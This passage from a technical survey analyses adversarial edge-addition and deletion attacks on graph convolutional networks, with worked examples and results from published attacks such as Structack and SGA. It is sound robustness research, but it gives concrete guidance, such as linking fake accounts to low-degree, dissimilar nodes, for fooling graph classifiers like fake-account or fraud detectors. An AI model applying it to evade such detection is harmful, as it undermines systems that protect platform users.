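With three edges, the unseen nodes' absolute weight is lower if the attacker joins $a$, $b$ and $c$ to one another, but their share of the total weight is lower if the attacker adds the edges at $t$. The absolute weight depends only on the paths to unseen nodes. Because $t$ is at the end of these paths, raising $\tilde d_t$ from 4 to 7 multiplies the weight by $\sqrt{4/7} \approx 0.756$. The neighbours are in the middle, so raising their $\tilde d$ from 5 to 7 multiplies the weight by $5/7 \approx 0.714$.

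The share also depends on the weight of the observed nodes. New neighbours add their own weight, raising the total from 1.151 to 1.491. Joining $a$, $b$ and $c$ adds no new nodes and lowers the total to 1.009, so part of the reduction in the unseen nodes' weight is an overall reduction in weight. Under the mean, the total is always 1, so the weight and the share are the same number.

For an attacker predicting which class will score highest, the unseen nodes' share of the total weight is usually more useful than their absolute weight. If every weight halved, the interval of possible leads would be half as wide, but the observed part of the lead would also halve, so the order of the classes would be just as uncertain. The absolute weight is useful for predicting the size of the scores.

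Symmetric normalisation makes the absolute weight of unseen nodes harder to reduce than it is under the mean. Adding $m$ edges between $t$ and fully observed parts of the graph multiplies this weight by $\sqrt{n/(n+m)}$. Halving it therefore takes $3n$ edges, which is twelve in the example, compared with four under the mean.

Under the symmetric rule, it also takes fewer unseen nodes behind the new neighbours to cancel the benefit of adding edges. Suppose the attacker adds one edge to a node with three other neighbours, one of which is unseen and has no other edges. Under the mean, the unseen nodes' share of the weight falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Under the symmetric rule, their weight falls only from 0.636 to 0.632, because the new path to an unseen node cancels almost all of the reduction.

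Under the symmetric rule, the new neighbours' own degrees also matter. Suppose the attacker links $t$ to three well-connected nodes, each with $\tilde d = 100$, whose 98 other neighbours are all observed and equally well connected. The unobserved weight falls to 0.481 as before, since it does not depend on the new neighbours' degrees. But these nodes and their surroundings add so little weight that the share falls only from 0.553 to 0.538. If the new neighbours have no other edges, it falls to 0.323. Under the mean, the share is 0.257 in both cases. An attacker who does not know the normalisation would therefore do best to choose new neighbours with few edges.

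### Sum aggregation, attention and more layers

Some networks sum the neighbours' representations without dividing. Each path then has a weight of 1, and a node's influence is the number of paths that lead to it. In the example, 9 of the 19 two-step paths from $t$ end at unseen nodes (47%). Giving $t$ four new neighbours that have no other edges raises the total to 31 paths and lowers the share to 29%, but the nine paths to unseen nodes keep their full weight. The attacker gains only by adding observed weight, and the interval of possible leads does not narrow. In deeper networks of this type, added edges can increase the unobserved weight, because they create new paths to unseen nodes without removing any.

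*ATEX-CF* (2026) explains a network's prediction by looking for small changes to the graph that would reverse it. It uses a simplified model in which each neighbour adds a term to the target's score that does not depend on any node's degree. When the existing neighbours all support the predicted class, deleting edges can only remove terms that are zero or positive, while adding an edge to a suitable node of another class adds a negative term. The model deliberately leaves out normalisation and shifts in attention, which simplifies the argument. But without them the existing neighbours can never lose weight, so the model cannot represent dilution as it occurs in a GCN.

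A graph attention network (GAT) computes each neighbour's weight from the features of both nodes, and the weights at each node sum to one. Adding a neighbour therefore reduces the weights of the existing ones, by an amount that depends on the new neighbour's features. Suppose that $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ get equal weight at $t$, and that the weights at $a$, $b$ and $c$ are also equal. If four new neighbours with fully observed surroundings each get as much weight as an existing one, the unseen nodes' share falls from 0.45 to 0.225, as it does under the mean. If each gets a tenth as much, the share falls only to 0.409, and if each gets twice as much, it falls to 0.15.

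Xu and colleagues note that their proof also covers such networks, using a random walk biased towards some neighbours. But the weights that $a$ gives to its unseen neighbours in these networks depend on their features, so the attacker cannot compute the unobserved share from counts alone, which was possible for the GCN under mean normalisation.

Residual connections, which add a node's previous representation to its new one, make the walk more likely to stay at its current node. Xu and colleagues compared trained GCNs of this type with a walk that has an extra 0.4 probability of staying put at each step, and found that the two roughly matched. If the walk otherwise moves as before, the unobserved share in the example falls from 0.45 to $0.6^2 \cdot 0.45 = 0.162$ before any edges are added. Adding four edges at $t$ still halves it, to 0.081.

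With more layers, the attacker has to see further. In a network of $L$ layers with mean normalisation, the share is still an average over the $n$ options for the first step:

$$u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in \tilde N(t)} q_i^{(L-1)}$$

Here $q_i^{(L-1)}$ is the chance that a walk of $L-1$ steps from node $i$ ends at an unobserved node. In a three-layer network, the new neighbours' neighbours can also lead to unobserved nodes. With four or more layers, a walk from an old neighbour can return to $t$ and then reach an unobserved node, so new edges at $t$ also change $q_i^{(L-1)}$ for the old neighbours.

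With a third layer, the unobserved share in the example is 0.4275. The effect of adding four edges at $t$ then depends on the nodes two steps beyond the new neighbours. If the new neighbours have no other edges, the share falls to 0.186, a larger reduction than with two layers. If each new neighbour instead has three observed neighbours, each with three unseen neighbours, the share falls only to 0.366. A two-layer network would give 0.225 in both cases, so an attacker who checks only one step beyond the new neighbours can greatly overestimate the effect on a deeper network.

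In very deep networks, edges at the target may not matter much. Xu and colleagues point out that a walk in a densely connected part of a graph spreads almost evenly over it within a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of its size. By then, the walk's position barely depends on where it started, so a few edges there cannot change much. In a sparse, tree-like part, the walk stays local for longer. In their Google+ example, a walk from the centre soon covered almost the entire graph, while one from the outskirts covered very little until it reached the centre after about five steps. GCNs usually have two or three layers, so this should matter little for most targets, but it could matter for accounts in the dense core of a social network.

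### What experiments show about degree

In the formulas for all the normalisations, added edges change a target's weights more when the target has few neighbours. In the symmetric formula only, new neighbours also carry more weight when they have few edges of their own. Two studies measured effects of this kind, both with symmetric normalisation.

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker the complete graph but no features, labels or information about the model. They showed that a neighbour's influence in the linearised network shrinks with the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. To test whether this holds for a real GCN, they sorted the nodes of five graphs into ten equal groups by degree. They then added random edges between each pair of groups, up to 5% of the graph's edges, and trained a GCN on each result. Accuracy was lowest when the new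 edges joined low-degree nodes to each other. In a second test, edges between distant nodes did more damage than edges between close ones, probably because distant nodes more often belong to different communities and classes.

Their attack, Structack, combines the two findings. It picks the nodes with the lowest degree, or the lowest score on a similar measure of importance, and links them in pairs whose positions in the graph are as dissimilar as possible. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained after each attack had changed up to 5% of the edges. "Best Structack" is the most damaging of seven variants for each graph, which slightly favours Structack. The last column shows the accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks that also use labels, features or the model.

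| Graph | No attack | Random edges | Best Structack | Best attack with more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Citeseer | 71.9% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Cora-ML | 85.1% | 82.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Polblogs | 94.7% | 83.6% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

On Cora and Cora-ML, choosing nodes by their position in the graph lowered the GCN's accuracy by about two points more than adding random edges did. On Citeseer, the attack lowered accuracy only slightly, by less than the variation between runs. The large drop on Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, may be partly due to the number of edges added. Polblogs is dense, so a budget of 5% of its edges allows about 0.7 new edges per node, compared with 0.1 on Cora.

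Degree seems to have mattered more than distance. Variants that picked low-degree nodes and paired them at random did better than several that picked nodes by other measures but paired them carefully. This agrees with the formula, but an edge between two low-degree nodes both gives each node a new neighbour with a large weight and removes much of the weight of its old neighbours. Hussain and colleagues did not separate these effects and left other normalisations to future work.

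Structack is also a poisoning attack, so some of the damage may come from training on a changed graph rather than from diluted neighbourhoods. Zhan and Pei found this effect with Metattack, an older poisoning attack that concentrates its changes around the training nodes. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, a GCN reached 55.9% accuracy when trained on the usual nodes and 80.5% when trained on the validation nodes of the same changed graph. Structack does not know which nodes are for training, so it probably depends less on this effect.

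Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this complication by attacking a GCN that is already trained. Each attack has one target and adds edges only at that target. To choose the new neighbours, they define the "noise" of a possible edge between target $u$ and another node $v$. In the notation used here, with $\tilde d$ taken before the edge is added, it is

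$$\text{noise}(u,v) = \frac{\text{dissimilarity}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_u + 1)(\tilde d_v + 1)}}$$

The dissimilarity compares the class probabilities that a substitute GCN gives the two nodes. Fang and colleagues make the simplifying assumptions that the GCN has one layer, that the features encode each node's class, and that the target's neighbours mostly share its class. Under these assumptions, they prove that low-degree targets are easier to attack and that low-degree new neighbours have more effect. They also prove that, among new neighbours of equal degree, dissimilar ones have more effect.

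The proof shows that the old neighbours lose weight when the new edge is added. But the target's degree affects every neighbour's term equally, including the new one's, so it cancels when the terms are compared. Low-degree targets are vulnerable in this model mainly because they have few neighbours to outweigh the new one. Suppose the target starts with $\tilde d = 4$, each of its neighbours has $\tilde d = 5$, and the target's own term is treated like a neighbour's. A new neighbour with no other edges then has about 40% as much weight as the four existing terms together, while one with 99 edges, including the new one, has about 6%. Under mean normalisation, the figure would be 25% in both cases.

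When Fang and colleagues rank possible edges at one target, they drop the target's degree from the formula because it is the same for every edge. The ranking therefore leaves out how much weight the existing neighbours lose, which is reasonable for an attacker who sees the whole graph. But it also leaves out whether a new neighbour leads to unobserved nodes, which an attacker with a partial view would need to check.

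Their simplest attack adds the edges with the most noise. It changed the prediction for 75% of targets on Cora, 62% on Citeseer and 91% on Pubmed. Their best attack uses noise only to narrow down the candidates, then computes how each would change the target's probability in the substitute GCN. This calculation includes the weight lost by the old neighbours. The best attack changed the prediction for 97%, 95% and 98% of targets, although much of the improvement probably comes from choosing more harmful features and combinations. They drew 1,000 targets per graph at random from the test nodes, so some successes may be nodes the network misclassified from the start.

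The nodes that the best attack linked to its targets had an average degree of 1.9 on Cora, 1.8 on Citeseer and 1.2 on Pubmed, compared with 4.1, 3.5 and 4.5 for all nodes in these graphs. Fang and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the candidates had already passed a filter that divides by the square root of their degree, which partly built in a preference for low degrees. Hussain and colleagues tried all combinations of degree without such a filter. Their heat map is better evidence for the role of degree, even though it measures overall accuracy rather than the effect on one target.

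Attention made the same attacks less reliable. On Cora, the best attack succeeded for 92% of targets against the linearised network but only 66% against a GAT. The rates were 91% and 67% on Citeseer, and 96% and 90% on Pubmed. The attacker chose the edges using a substitute GCN, so the GAT figures measure how well those edges transfer. An attack designed for the GAT might do better.

According to *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025), most earlier work attacks low-degree nodes because they are less robust. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) found that low-degree nodes are also important when the network classifies whole graphs, but adds that changes at high-degree nodes reach more of the graph. This wider reach is of little use to an attacker with one target.

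The usual budgets in these experiments would allow only moderate dilution. Fang and colleagues let the attacker add as many edges as the target already has, so $m = n - 1$. Even if all the new neighbours had fully observed surroundings, the unobserved share would stay slightly above half its original value under mean normalisation, and the unobserved weight would fall by less than 30% under the symmetric rule. Since success rates exceed 90%, most of the effect must come from what the new neighbours' features add to the scores. A direct test of dilution would need new neighbours whose features favour no class, but Fang and colleagues looked for dissimilar ones and Hussain and colleagues ignored features.

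## When the added edges change the predicted class

Dilution narrows the range of leads that the unseen nodes could produce, which makes the output easier to predict. Dilution alone does not normally change the predicted class. The new neighbours must also pull the target towards another class.

In the running example under mean normalisation, with every $z_j$ between −1 and 1, suppose $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ now all have $z = +1$. Before the attack, the lead is between 0.10 and 1.00, so the network classifies the target correctly whatever the unseen nodes contain. The attacker then links $t$ to four nodes with $z = 0$, each of which has one further neighbour, also at 0. The range shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.60, so the attacker knows the output more precisely, but the lowest possible lead has gone up.

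Dilution alone can change the predicted class in a two-layer network if the target's own features favour the wrong class and only its neighbourhood corrects them. In a one-layer network, neutral neighbours shrink every existing term by the same factor, so the lead keeps its sign. In a two-layer network, a walk can also go to a new neighbour and come back, which increases the weight of the target's own features. With $t$ at −1 and all its old surroundings at +1, for example, the lead starts at 0.575, and seven neutral neighbours bring it to −0.03. A fake account with a convincing profile and suspicious friends would be such a target.

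### The condition for a certain change

Let $\pi'_j$ and $u'$ be the influences and the unobserved share after the attack, and let $O'$ contain all observed nodes, including the new neighbours. The rival class is certain to overtake the correct one if

$$\sum_{j \in O'} \pi'_j z_j < -u' z^+$$

where $z^+$ is the highest value an unseen node could have. The observed part must be negative by more than the largest contribution the unseen nodes could make in the other direction. If $z^+ = 1$, it must be below $-u'$.

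The prediction is certain to be wrong if one rival class overtakes $y$ whatever the unseen nodes contain, although the attacker might still not know which wrong class the network will predict. With several rivals, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because one rival could overtake $y$ for some contents of the unseen nodes and another for the rest.

Succeeding on average requires much less. An attacker who expects the unseen nodes to cancel out needs only the observed part to be negative, but will be wrong about some targets. Published success rates are averages over many targets, so an attacker cannot conclude from even a 90% rate that a particular attack will work.

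### One, four or nine edges

Suppose each added neighbour has $z = -1$ and one further neighbour, also at −1. With $m$ added edges and an average of $\bar z$ over the nine unseen nodes, the lead is

$$\frac{4 - m}{(4+m)^2} + \frac{1.2 - \frac{m}{3} + 1.8\,\bar z}{4+m}$$

The first term covers walks that stay at $t$ on the first step and then end at one of four nodes with value +1 or one of $m$ nodes with value −1. The second covers walks that leave $t$ on the first step. A walk through an old neighbour ends at $t$ or that neighbour with probability 2/5 and at an unseen node with probability 3/5. A walk through a new neighbour returns to $t$, stays at the neighbour, or moves on, each with probability 1/3, so its average value is $\frac13 - \frac13 - \frac13 = -\frac13$.

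| Added edges | Observed part | Unobserved share | Lead if unseen nodes are all −1 | Lead if they average 0 | Lead if they are all +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.360 | **−0.067** | 0.293 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.257 | −0.208 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| 4 | −0.017 | 0.225 | −0.242 | **−0.017** | 0.208 |
| 8 | −0.150 | 0.150 | −0.300 | −0.150 | 0.000 |
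| 9 | −0.168 | 0.138 | −0.307 | −0.168 | **−0.030** |

One added edge changes the predicted class if the unseen nodes are all −1. It takes four if they average zero, and nine if they are all +1, because eight produce only a tie. An attacker who cannot tell these cases apart needs nine edges to be certain of changing the class.

The individual weights confirm the totals:

| Nodes | $z$ | Weight, no added edges | Weight, four edges | Weight, nine edges |
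|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | +1 | 0.2125 | 0.2573 | 0.2828 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ together | +1 | 0.3375 | 0.1219 | 0.0639 |
| Nine unseen nodes together | unknown | 0.4500 | 0.2250 | 0.1385 |
| New neighbours together | −1 | – | 0.2292 | 0.2840 |
| Their further neighbours together | −1 | – | 0.1667 | 0.2308 |

Each column adds up to 1, apart from rounding. With four edges, the observed nodes at −1 have a total weight of 0.396, against 0.379 for those at +1, a small difference that the unseen nodes could easily reverse. With nine edges, the totals are 0.515 and 0.347. The unseen nodes cannot reverse this difference of 0.168, because their total weight is only 0.138.

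Many of the added edges are needed only to guarantee success. If each of the nine unseen nodes is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, four edges succeed half the time, six succeed 91% of the time and seven succeed 99.8% of the time. A guarantee takes nine edges, but the last two are needed only when all nine unseen nodes are +1. If homophily makes +1 four times as likely as −1, the probability of that case rises to 13%, and four, six and seven edges succeed 2%, 26% and 87% of the time.

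The new neighbours' other connections are just as important. If their only edge is the one to $t$, half of the walks that reach them return to $t$, which is at +1, and cancel the half that stay. The observed part then never becomes negative, however many edges the attacker adds. If each new neighbour has three further neighbours, all at −1, five added edges are enough for certainty. An attacker who creates new accounts would therefore have to link them to other accounts of the desired class as well as to the target.

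Under symmetric normalisation, the three thresholds would be zero, three and six instead of one, four and nine. The unseen nodes have more weight because they have few edges, so if they are all −1, the network misclassifies the target before the attack. But the new neighbours and their further neighbours also have few edges, so they gain weight too.

### Trying every single edge on Cora and Citeseer

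Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, measured how often changing one edge is enough to change a node's predicted class when the attacker can see everything. They trained a two-layer GCN with symmetric normalisation and kept its weights fixed. For every node in the graph, they tried each possible change to a single edge at that node and checked whether its predicted class changed. They used the largest connected part of each graph, which has 2,485 nodes in Cora and 2,100 in Citeseer.

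| Permitted change | Predictions changed, Cora | Predictions changed, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Deleting one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

The search was exhaustive, so no attack limited to one edge at the target could do better on this network. The last row is identical to the first, so every node whose predicted class a deletion could change was also vulnerable to an addition. Many of the vulnerable nodes looked safe, including one in Cora that had a degree of 12 and only nodes of its own class within two hops.

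These figures count changed predictions, not new errors. In the same paper's accuracy tests, the GCN misclassified about 13% of test nodes on Cora and 29% on Citeseer without any attack, so some of the changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected it. Another weakness is that the network was trained on the same graph it was tested on. *EvA* (2025), which searches for attacks with an evolutionary algorithm, avoids this set-up because a network could appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. Memorising would make the GCN look safer than it is, though, so it cannot explain the high rates.

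These rates are an upper limit for an attacker with a partial view. Chen and colleagues could test each of more than 2,000 new neighbours on the real network and needed only one of them to work. An attacker who cannot see part of the neighbourhood or query the network has to choose without testing. In the example, one edge chosen this way is enough only if the unseen nodes happen to favour the rival class.

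### Why adding works better than deleting

Chen and colleagues explain the gap using the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics. It is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far from its original value. One extreme added input is enough to do this to a mean, while for a median half the inputs must be bad. Deleting inputs from a mean cannot have an unlimited effect, because the result is still an average of the remaining values.

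This explains why additions have the greater potential, but real features are finite, as the paper acknowledges. When every $z_j$ lies between −1 and 1, the advantage of additions is less clear. In a one-layer network with mean normalisation, adding a neighbour at −1 and deleting one at +1 both lower the sum of the $z_j$ by 1. Only the denominator differs, and it does not affect the sign, so both changes reverse the prediction in the same cases.

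The same point applies to a calculation by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*. They treat the neighbours as voters, with $n_1$ for the predicted class and $n_2$ for another, and define confidence as $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. They then compare adding a new edge of small weight $\delta$ to the other class with reducing an existing edge by $\delta$:

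$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta} \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}$$

When the predicted class has more votes than the other class ($n_1 > n_2$), adding a small amount $\delta$ to the other class's votes lowers confidence more than deleting $\delta$ from the predicted class's votes. With five votes against two, confidence starts at 71%. Adding one whole vote lowers it to 62.5%, while deleting one lowers it only to 67%. The larger fall is a form of dilution, and it explains why attacks that follow the gradient (the effect of a very small change on the output) nearly always add edges. Yet both changes reduce the majority from three votes to two, and overturning it takes four additions or four deletions.

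The gap between 80% and 14% is probably largely because an attacker has far more edges to choose from when adding than when deleting. An average node in Cora has about four edges to delete, but it could be linked to roughly 2,480 other nodes. Some of those will have features and surroundings that strongly favour another class. Deleting an edge gives more weight to the remaining neighbours, which mostly share the target's class.

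Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, also found that deleting edges has a limited effect. They tried deleting each edge within two hops of each test node, one at a time, rather than only the target's own edges. The GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.7% on Cora, from 71.6% to 62.5% on Citeseer and from 79.9% to 71.8% on Pubmed. On a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where the task was to detect abnormal transactions, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.2%.

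Sometimes deleting edges cannot change the predicted class. *ATEX-CF* gives the example of a model that approves loans for applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. The model rejects an applicant with an income of 6 and three connections. Deleting edges only takes her further from approval, but adding one connection would reverse the decision.

In the running example, deletion alone also fails. Removing one, two or all three of the target's edges raises its lowest possible lead from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.40 and 1.00, because the observed nodes all favour the correct class. But deletion does remove the unseen nodes' influence, and with fewer changes than dilution. If the attacker deletes all three edges and then adds one to a node at −1 with a further neighbour at −1, the lead is certain to be −0.17 after four changes instead of nine. Deletion could therefore usefully complement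 addition for an attacker with a partial view, which the single-edge experiment could not show. However, a user would notice losing every connection, and a published paper's references cannot be deleted.

### Why attacks link dissimilar nodes

Suppose a node averages over $n$ sets of features, with mean $\bar x$, and gains a neighbour with features $x_v$. The mean then moves by

$$\frac{x_v - \bar x}{n+1}$$

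A neighbour that resembles the existing ones barely moves it. Dissimilarity is not sufficient, however, since the difference must also point towards another class.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed this preference in several attacks on Cora-ML. They measured the similarity of two papers as the number of listed words found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. After an attack, the targets had many more neighbours with low similarity. In one case, the attack by Zügner and colleagues removed an edge between the target and a paper with similarity 0.113, then linked the target to two papers that shared no listed words with it. Wu and colleagues also found that changing features alone generally failed to change the class. Altering a word affects only one feature in the average, whereas an edge affects all of them.

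Since dissimilar nodes usually belong to different classes, such attacks reduce homophily. Liu and colleagues used their own attack to change up to 5% of the edges before training. On Cora, the share of edges within a class fell from 74.4% to 70.2%, and a GCN's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 68.7%. On Citeseer, the share fell from 58.7% to 54.9% and accuracy from 69.9% to 55.7%. If every change were an added edge between classes, the expected shares would be 70.9% and 55.9%, close to the measured ones.

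Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove a related result for almost the same network as in the example, with two linear layers and mean normalisation. They assume that features reflect class with some uniform noise, that nodes near the training nodes have equal degrees, and that every node has the same share of neighbours in its own class. If that share is high enough, a single change can reduce the target's margin only if it adds an edge between nodes of different classes or removes one between nodes of the same class. Not every such change reduces the margin.

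### Limits of the calculation

The certainty condition is exact only for a linearised network. With ReLU, a node no longer has a fixed $z_j$ that the attacker can multiply by its weight. Even an attacker with the real network's gradients can misjudge the effect of a whole edge, because the gradient describes only a very small change. Wu and colleagues compared an attack that uses ordinary gradients with one that averages them along the path from no edge to a full edge. Of 100 random targets on each of three graphs, 4–6% were still correctly classified after the attack with ordinary gradients, and 0–1% after the attack with averaged gradients. The experiment by Chen and colleagues used a real GCN with ReLU, so it does not depend on the linear approximation, but it provides no guarantee for an attacker who cannot see the whole graph.

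An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights needs a safety margin. If a substitute model estimates the new nodes' value as −1 but the true value is −0.9, the attacker needs ten edges in the worst case instead of nine. If the true value is −0.5 or closer to zero, no number of edges guarantees a change, because so much weight returns to the target itself. The attacker may never discover the mistake. The one-hop attack by Gao and colleagues doesn't use the real model's outputs, even to choose settings or select which attack to use, so the attacker cannot confirm that a change worked.

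Retraining after the attack changes every $z_j$, so the guarantee no longer holds, but the attack may still succeed. When Wu and colleagues retrained a GCN after attacks on 40 targets each in Cora-ML and Citeseer, it classified at most 5% of them correctly. These attackers saw the whole graph, and the targets included nodes that the network had initially classified with very little confidence. Adding a few edges at one unlabelled node probably changes the retrained weights only slightly, but the attacker cannot prove this without the training data.

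The condition still holds in graphs with little homophily, but the usual guesses about classes can fail. A node's unseen neighbours are no longer likely to share its class, and linking the target to another class may not be the most damaging choice. Zhu and colleagues show that an edge between two nodes of the same class can reduce the margin when both have enough neighbours. If there are two classes, the target has four neighbours and the new neighbour has ten, this happens when fewer than 34% of each node's neighbours share its class. The new neighbour then passes on mostly features of the other class, despite sharing the target's class. With seven classes, as in Cora, the target would need at least six neighbours for this to happen.

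Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, found that attacks on Squirrel, a graph with little homophily, increased the share of edges within a class while accuracy fell. On Chameleon, the similarity of two nodes' own features did not distinguish added edges from original ones, but the similarity of their neighbours' features did. The paper also offers a proof that attacks favour pairs with dissimilar neighbourhoods, but each pair's similarity in the proof is multiplied by a factor that can be positive or negative, so the measurements are better evidence. The measurements agree with the example, where the same new neighbour can be useless or effective depending on its own connections.

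Adding many edges can also change the target's true class. Dai and colleagues warn that even two deletions may be too many in sparse graphs, because the true class might change along with the prediction. After nine additions in the example, nine of the target's twelve neighbours belong to the rival class. The new prediction might be right if the target were a paper and the edges were real citations, but it would still be wrong for a fake account, whose true class does not depend on its friends.

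## How close to the target the edges must be

An attacker who changes the graph after training has to add edges near the target, because edges beyond a certain distance don't affect the network's output for the target. This limit is exact for any trained GCN, with or without ReLU, because it depends only on which nodes the network averages over.

### The limit for a trained network

The last layer computes the output for $t$ by combining the representations of $t$ and its neighbours, using row $t$ of $\hat A$. The layer before it computes those representations using the rows of $t$ and its neighbours. Continuing back to the first layer, an $L$-layer network uses the rows of all nodes within $L-1$ hops of $t$. It also uses the features of nodes exactly $L$ hops away, but not their rows.

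Under mean normalisation, a new edge between $u$ and $v$ changes only rows $u$ and $v$ of the normalised adjacency matrix. It can change the output for $t$ only if at least one of the two nodes is within $L-1$ hops of $t$. In a two-layer network, that node must be the target or one of its neighbours.

Under symmetric normalisation, the weight of $u$ in its neighbours' rows also depends on the degree of $u$. If $u$ is $L$ hops from the target, one of its neighbours is $L-1$ hops from the target, and the network uses that neighbour's row. An added edge can therefore affect the target's output if its nearer endpoint is at most $L$ hops away. For sum aggregation and attention, the limit is $L-1$ hops, as it is for the mean, because the sender's degree does not affect the weights.

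In the running example, suppose one of the nine unseen nodes gains an edge to a node elsewhere in the graph. Under the mean, nothing changes for $t$. Under the symmetric rule, the unseen node's $\tilde d$ rises from 2 to 3 and its weight falls from 0.071 to 0.058. Even if all nine gain such an edge, the unobserved share falls only from 55% to 50%, whereas a single edge from $t$ to a new neighbour with no other edges lowers it from 55% to 44%. Edges at the rim are also hard to place deliberately, since the attacker usually cannot see the rim. Adding them to rim nodes the attacker can see reduces the weight of the observed nodes and so raises the unobserved share.

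Wu, Long and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding limit for features in *LINKTELLER*: changing a node's features can affect only the scores of nodes whose receptive field includes it. They use this limit to uncover secret edges. Their attacker supplies the features, scales those of one node slightly and checks which nodes' scores change. In a one-layer GCN, every change in another node's scores reveals an edge, while in a deeper one a large change only makes an edge likely. An attacker with a partial view could use the same method to identify the unseen neighbours, provided the model accepts altered features and returns scores.

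When the attacker adds several edges, the limit applies to the changed graph. An edge far from $t$ has no effect on its own, but it can come into range if another added edge links $t$ to one of its endpoints. This is why the connections of the new neighbours mattered so much in the previous section.

### How the effect shrinks with distance

For the linearised network with mean normalisation, random walks on the old and new graphs can follow the same steps until the walk on the new graph crosses the added edge. The influence that the edge moves from some nodes to others is therefore at most the probability that this walk crosses it.

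In the example, the walk crosses a new edge at $t$ with probability $\frac15 + \frac15 \cdot \frac15 = 0.24$, either on the first step or after staying at $t$ for one step. It crosses a new edge at $a$ with probability $\frac14 \cdot \frac16 \approx 0.042$, because it must first go to $a$. If every $z_j$ lies between −1 and 1, the lead can change by at most twice the corresponding probability.

The difference accumulates when the attacker wants to change the target's class. Suppose again that $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have $z = +1$ and that the attacker links only to nodes with $z = -1$. The direct attack is the one from the previous section, where each new neighbour has one further neighbour with $z = -1$. The indirect attack spreads its edges evenly over $a$, $b$ and $c$.

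| Nine unseen nodes | Edges needed at $t$ | Edges needed at $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| All −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average 0 | 4 | 17 |
| All +1 | 9 | 31 |

An attacker who wants certainty needs nine direct edges or 31 indirect ones. The ratio is similar for dilution alone, since halving the unobserved share takes four edges at the target or 15 at the neighbours.

One advantage of indirect edges is that an attacker with a partial view needs to know only the new node's own features. In a two-layer network with mean normalisation, a walk from the target through $a$ ends at the new node, so the nodes around it do not affect the target's prediction. With a direct edge, the new node's neighbours also affect the prediction, including any the attacker cannot see.

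### The other end of the edge

If one end of an added edge is within the limit, the other may be anywhere in the graph, including parts the attacker cannot see. For example, the attacker might know an account's name but not its profile or friends. Linking $t$ to such a node raises the unobserved share in the example from 0.45 to at least 0.50, and to almost 0.60 if the new neighbour has very many friends. Linking $a$ to it raises the share to 0.467. In both cases, the new node adds more unobserved weight than the old unseen nodes lose.

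Hussain and colleagues found that adding an edge does more damage when the two nodes it joins are far apart. For each edge, they picked one node at random, sorted all the others into ten equal groups by their distance from it, and linked it to a random node from one group. The experiment had no target, so it doesn't show how close to a target an edge must be. It does suggest that the far end of an edge often works best in a different part of the graph, which may be where the attacker sees least.

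### A search restricted to the neighbourhood

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, used the distance limit to make attacks faster. Earlier attacks kept the whole graph in memory, although most of it could not affect the target. Their method, the simplified gradient-based attack (SGA), first trains a linearised GCN with $k$ layers as a substitute model, then extracts the nodes within $k$ hops of the target, usually with $k = 2$.

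This subgraph contains almost no useful nodes to connect to, so SGA adds candidates from the rest of the graph. These candidates belong to the class that the substitute ranks second for the target, and SGA keeps only one for each edge in the budget. It then adds or removes the edge with the strongest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats. When a new edge brings more nodes within $k$ hops of the target, SGA adds them to the subgraph.

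Li and colleagues use symmetric normalisation and must take the degrees from the full graph. If they counted only the edges inside the subgraph, the nodes at its rim would seem to have fewer neighbours than they do, and the target's scores would be wrong. An attacker who can see every node and edge within two hops of the target, but not the rim nodes' degrees, therefore cannot compute the output of a two-layer GCN exactly.

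They attacked 1,000 random test nodes on each of four graphs, with a budget equal to the target's degree, and retrained the models after each attack. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly.

| Graph | Average degree | No attack | Edges changed at the target | Edges changed at its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3.5 | 71.6% | 3.8% | 38.5% |
| Cora | 4.1 | 83.5% | 2.1% | 56.2% |
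| Pubmed | 4.5 | 86.5% | 2.0% | 70.7% |
| Reddit | 99.7 | 93.6% | 5.4% | 83.6% |

The indirect attack caused about half as much damage as the direct one on Citeseer, a third on Cora, a fifth on Pubmed and a ninth on Reddit. The order fits the formula, because a target with more neighbours gives less weight to each of them. But the first three graphs have similar degrees, so something else must explain most of the difference between them.

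The 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, limited here to edges, gave nearly the same accuracy as SGA on the three smaller graphs. On Pubmed, it took an average of 39.5 seconds for each direct attack and 120.8 seconds for each indirect one, while SGA took about 0.02 seconds for either. The older attack needed 769 KB to store the graph, and SGA needed 4 to 7 KB. Reddit was too large for the older attack, but SGA took 12 to 15 seconds and used 14 MB. These times exclude training the substitute model.

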